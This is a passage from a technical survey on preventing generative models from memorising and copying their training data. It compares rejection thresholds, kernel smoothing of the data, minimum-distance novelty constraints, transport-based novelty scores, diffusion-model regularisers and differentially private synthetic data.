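The GAN with the most copying was a BigGAN trained with data augmentation. This fits the earlier argument that augmentation helps the critic, but a generator that copies the training data is still a minimiser. Rejection reduced copying in this GAN too, without worsening its FID.

Bai and colleagues suggest starting with a threshold near the average distance from a training image to its nearest neighbour in the training set, which is 0.15 for CIFAR-10. Many real images are closer than that to another real image, so this threshold would reject a large part of even a perfect generator's batch. That may be why quality fell at thresholds above 0.13.

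Rejection is also weaker than a penalty. The paper describes it as adding a penalty term to the loss, but the term only cancels the contribution of the rejected outputs. Two generators with the same distribution of accepted outputs therefore have the same loss, even if one makes copies 1% of the time and the other 99%. Once an output is close to a training image, the method stops pulling it closer but does not push it away, much like early stopping applied to each output separately. If a generator already produced only copies, it would never fill a batch with accepted outputs, and training would stall.

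### Smoothing the training distribution

Another remedy keeps the distance and changes the distribution that the generator tries to match. Liang replaces $P_n$ with a smoothed version whose density at $x$, for one-dimensional data, is

$$\frac{1}{nb}\sum_{i=1}^n K\Big(\frac{x-x_i}{b}\Big),$$

where $K$ is a bump, such as a Gaussian, and the bandwidth $b$ sets its width. Adding fresh noise to the training images, but not to the generated ones, amounts to training on this distribution, so the copier is no longer the minimiser. Liang describes adding noise as a way to keep the generator from memorising the data. It costs almost no extra computation.

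The bandwidth is difficult to choose. *Transport Novelty Distance* (Hagemann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 2,000 training points on a circle and a generative model with adjustable smoothing. With little smoothing the model reproduced the training points, and with a lot it lost the shape of the circle. The Wasserstein distance to 1,000 held-out points was lowest at an intermediate level of smoothing. *Training-Free Generative Sampling via Moment-Matched Score Smoothing* (2026) reports the same trade-off for diffusion models, and notes that the distortion is much worse when the data lie sparsely on a curved sheet in a high-dimensional space.

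Photographs are data of that kind. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05 in each of the 3,072 values of a small colour image moves it a distance of about 2.8, but the result is the same picture with faint grain. A generator that matches the smoothed distribution perfectly therefore produces grainy copies. To blend one photograph into the next, the noise would have to be about as large as the difference between them, and noise that large would obscure the picture. *From Core to Detail* (2026), which trains invertible networks on noisy images, makes the related point that noise hides every direction in which the data vary less than the noise does, so its level has to be found by experiment.

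Smoothing the learned function may work better than smoothing the data. *Explicit Regularization for Flow Matching* (2026) studies models that learn a velocity field, which turns random noise into images. Without a restriction on the field, the best solution reproduces the training data. Adding an explicit smoothness penalty on the field gave errors comparable to or lower than those from well-tuned Gaussian smoothing of the training set.

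### Requiring a minimum distance from the training examples

One could also require every output to be a minimum distance from every training example. *On Generation in Metric Spaces* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) studies when this is possible. In its model, an adversary chooses a set from a known collection and reveals its members one at a time. The generator must eventually produce only members of the set that are more than $\varepsilon_g$ from every example revealed so far. A second threshold, $\varepsilon_a$, sets how finely the revealed examples must cover the set.

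If the collection is finite and $\varepsilon_g\le\varepsilon_a$, some generator is sure to succeed after a fixed number of sufficiently varied examples. When $\varepsilon_g$ is larger, no fixed number guarantees success for some finite collections. In finite-dimensional spaces, the size of the thresholds does not affect whether such a guarantee exists. In an infinite-dimensional space, a tiny change in a threshold can make even eventual success impossible.

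The theory assumes that no finite number of balls of a given radius can cover any of the sets, so there is always room for something new. Bounded data don't satisfy this assumption. In the running example, every number in $[0,1]$ lies within 1/8 of a training point, so a threshold of 1/8 leaves no permissible output, and a threshold of 1/16 excludes half of $P^*$. A generator whose outputs all satisfy the threshold therefore has the wrong distribution, and the error grows with the dataset unless the threshold shrinks, because more training points exclude more of $P^*$. A total ban on copying may also be undesirable. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) relaxes its novelty rule because a text generator sometimes has to quote a source.

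Hagemann and colleagues build a distance threshold $\tau$ into a score for generators of new crystal structures. They match generated and training examples by an optimal transport plan in a feature space. A matched pair at distance $x$ contributes $x-\tau$ if $x\ge\tau$ and $M(\tau-x)$ if $x<\tau$, where $M$ sets the penalty for being too close. The score is the average over pairs, and lower is better. A copy of the training set scores badly, whereas under W1 it would get the best possible score of zero.

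This score was proposed for evaluating generators. Minimising it as a training loss would replace copying with mode collapse, as the running example shows with $\tau=1/16$ and $M=1$. The copier scores 1/16 and the perfect generator 1/32, which is the right order. But a generator with only eight outputs, one on each side of each training point at a distance of exactly 1/16, scores 0.

### Newer methods for models without a critic

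Most recent work on preventing copying concerns diffusion models and their relatives, and some of it might carry over to GANs.

Chen and Slepčev (2026), in *Learning the Projection onto the Data Support*, assume that the data lie on one or more thin sheets. They train a network to move any point to the nearest point on the sheets, using a loss that a model cannot minimise by memorising the training set. They also prove bounds on the Wasserstein error for finite samples, and the method adapts to the dimension of the sheets. Of the recent proposals, this is the closest in aim to the left-inverse penalty, since both use a loss chosen so that the copier no longer minimises it.

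*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) adds a regulariser to diffusion training. The paper counts an output as a copy if the ratio of its distances to its nearest and second-nearest training images is below one third. On 4,096 small photographs of celebrities, the regulariser raised the 5th percentile of this ratio from 0.273 to 0.470, so the share of copies fell from more than 5% to less than 5%. The FID rose from 54.89 to 59.77. This overstates the loss of quality, because FID was measured against the training set, and a model that copies less should score somewhat worse on that comparison.

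*Signed Rectified Flow* (2026) instead treats the training distribution as a target to avoid. It steers each new image away from the path that leads from noise to the training images. That path has an exact formula, so no extra network is needed to compute it. In a stress test on ImageNet, the generated images were visibly farther from their nearest training images and still belonged to the right class.

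### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects each training example separately. A method is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one record in the dataset multiplies the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. If a hospital's generator would almost never produce a near copy of a patient's scan when trained without it, it will also almost never do so when trained with it. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, including the scan raises the probability by at most 10.5%. The protection is weaker for duplicates. If the dataset contains twenty copies of the scan, including them can multiply the probability by up to $e^{2}$, or about 7.4.

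Algorithms with this guarantee can be as accurate as the copier, up to logarithmic factors. *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries* (2026) credits Boedihardjo and colleagues with the first algorithm to reach the $n^{-1/d}$ rate in W1. *Geometry-Adaptive Mechanisms for Private Synthetic Data* (2026) gives a later algorithm's error as of order $(\varepsilon n)^{-1/d}$ for $d\ge2$, so privacy has the same effect as reducing the dataset from $n$ to $\varepsilon n$ points. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the error grows by a factor of 3.2 in two dimensions but only 1.26 in ten, where it is already large.

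These algorithms divide the space into cells at several scales and do not train a GAN. Making the critic's updates private is enough to give a GAN the same guarantee, and this is usually done by limiting each example's effect on the gradient and adding noise. The generator learns about the data only through the critic, so its updates reveal nothing more. However, the critic becomes noisier, and a generator trained against it may produce worse images.
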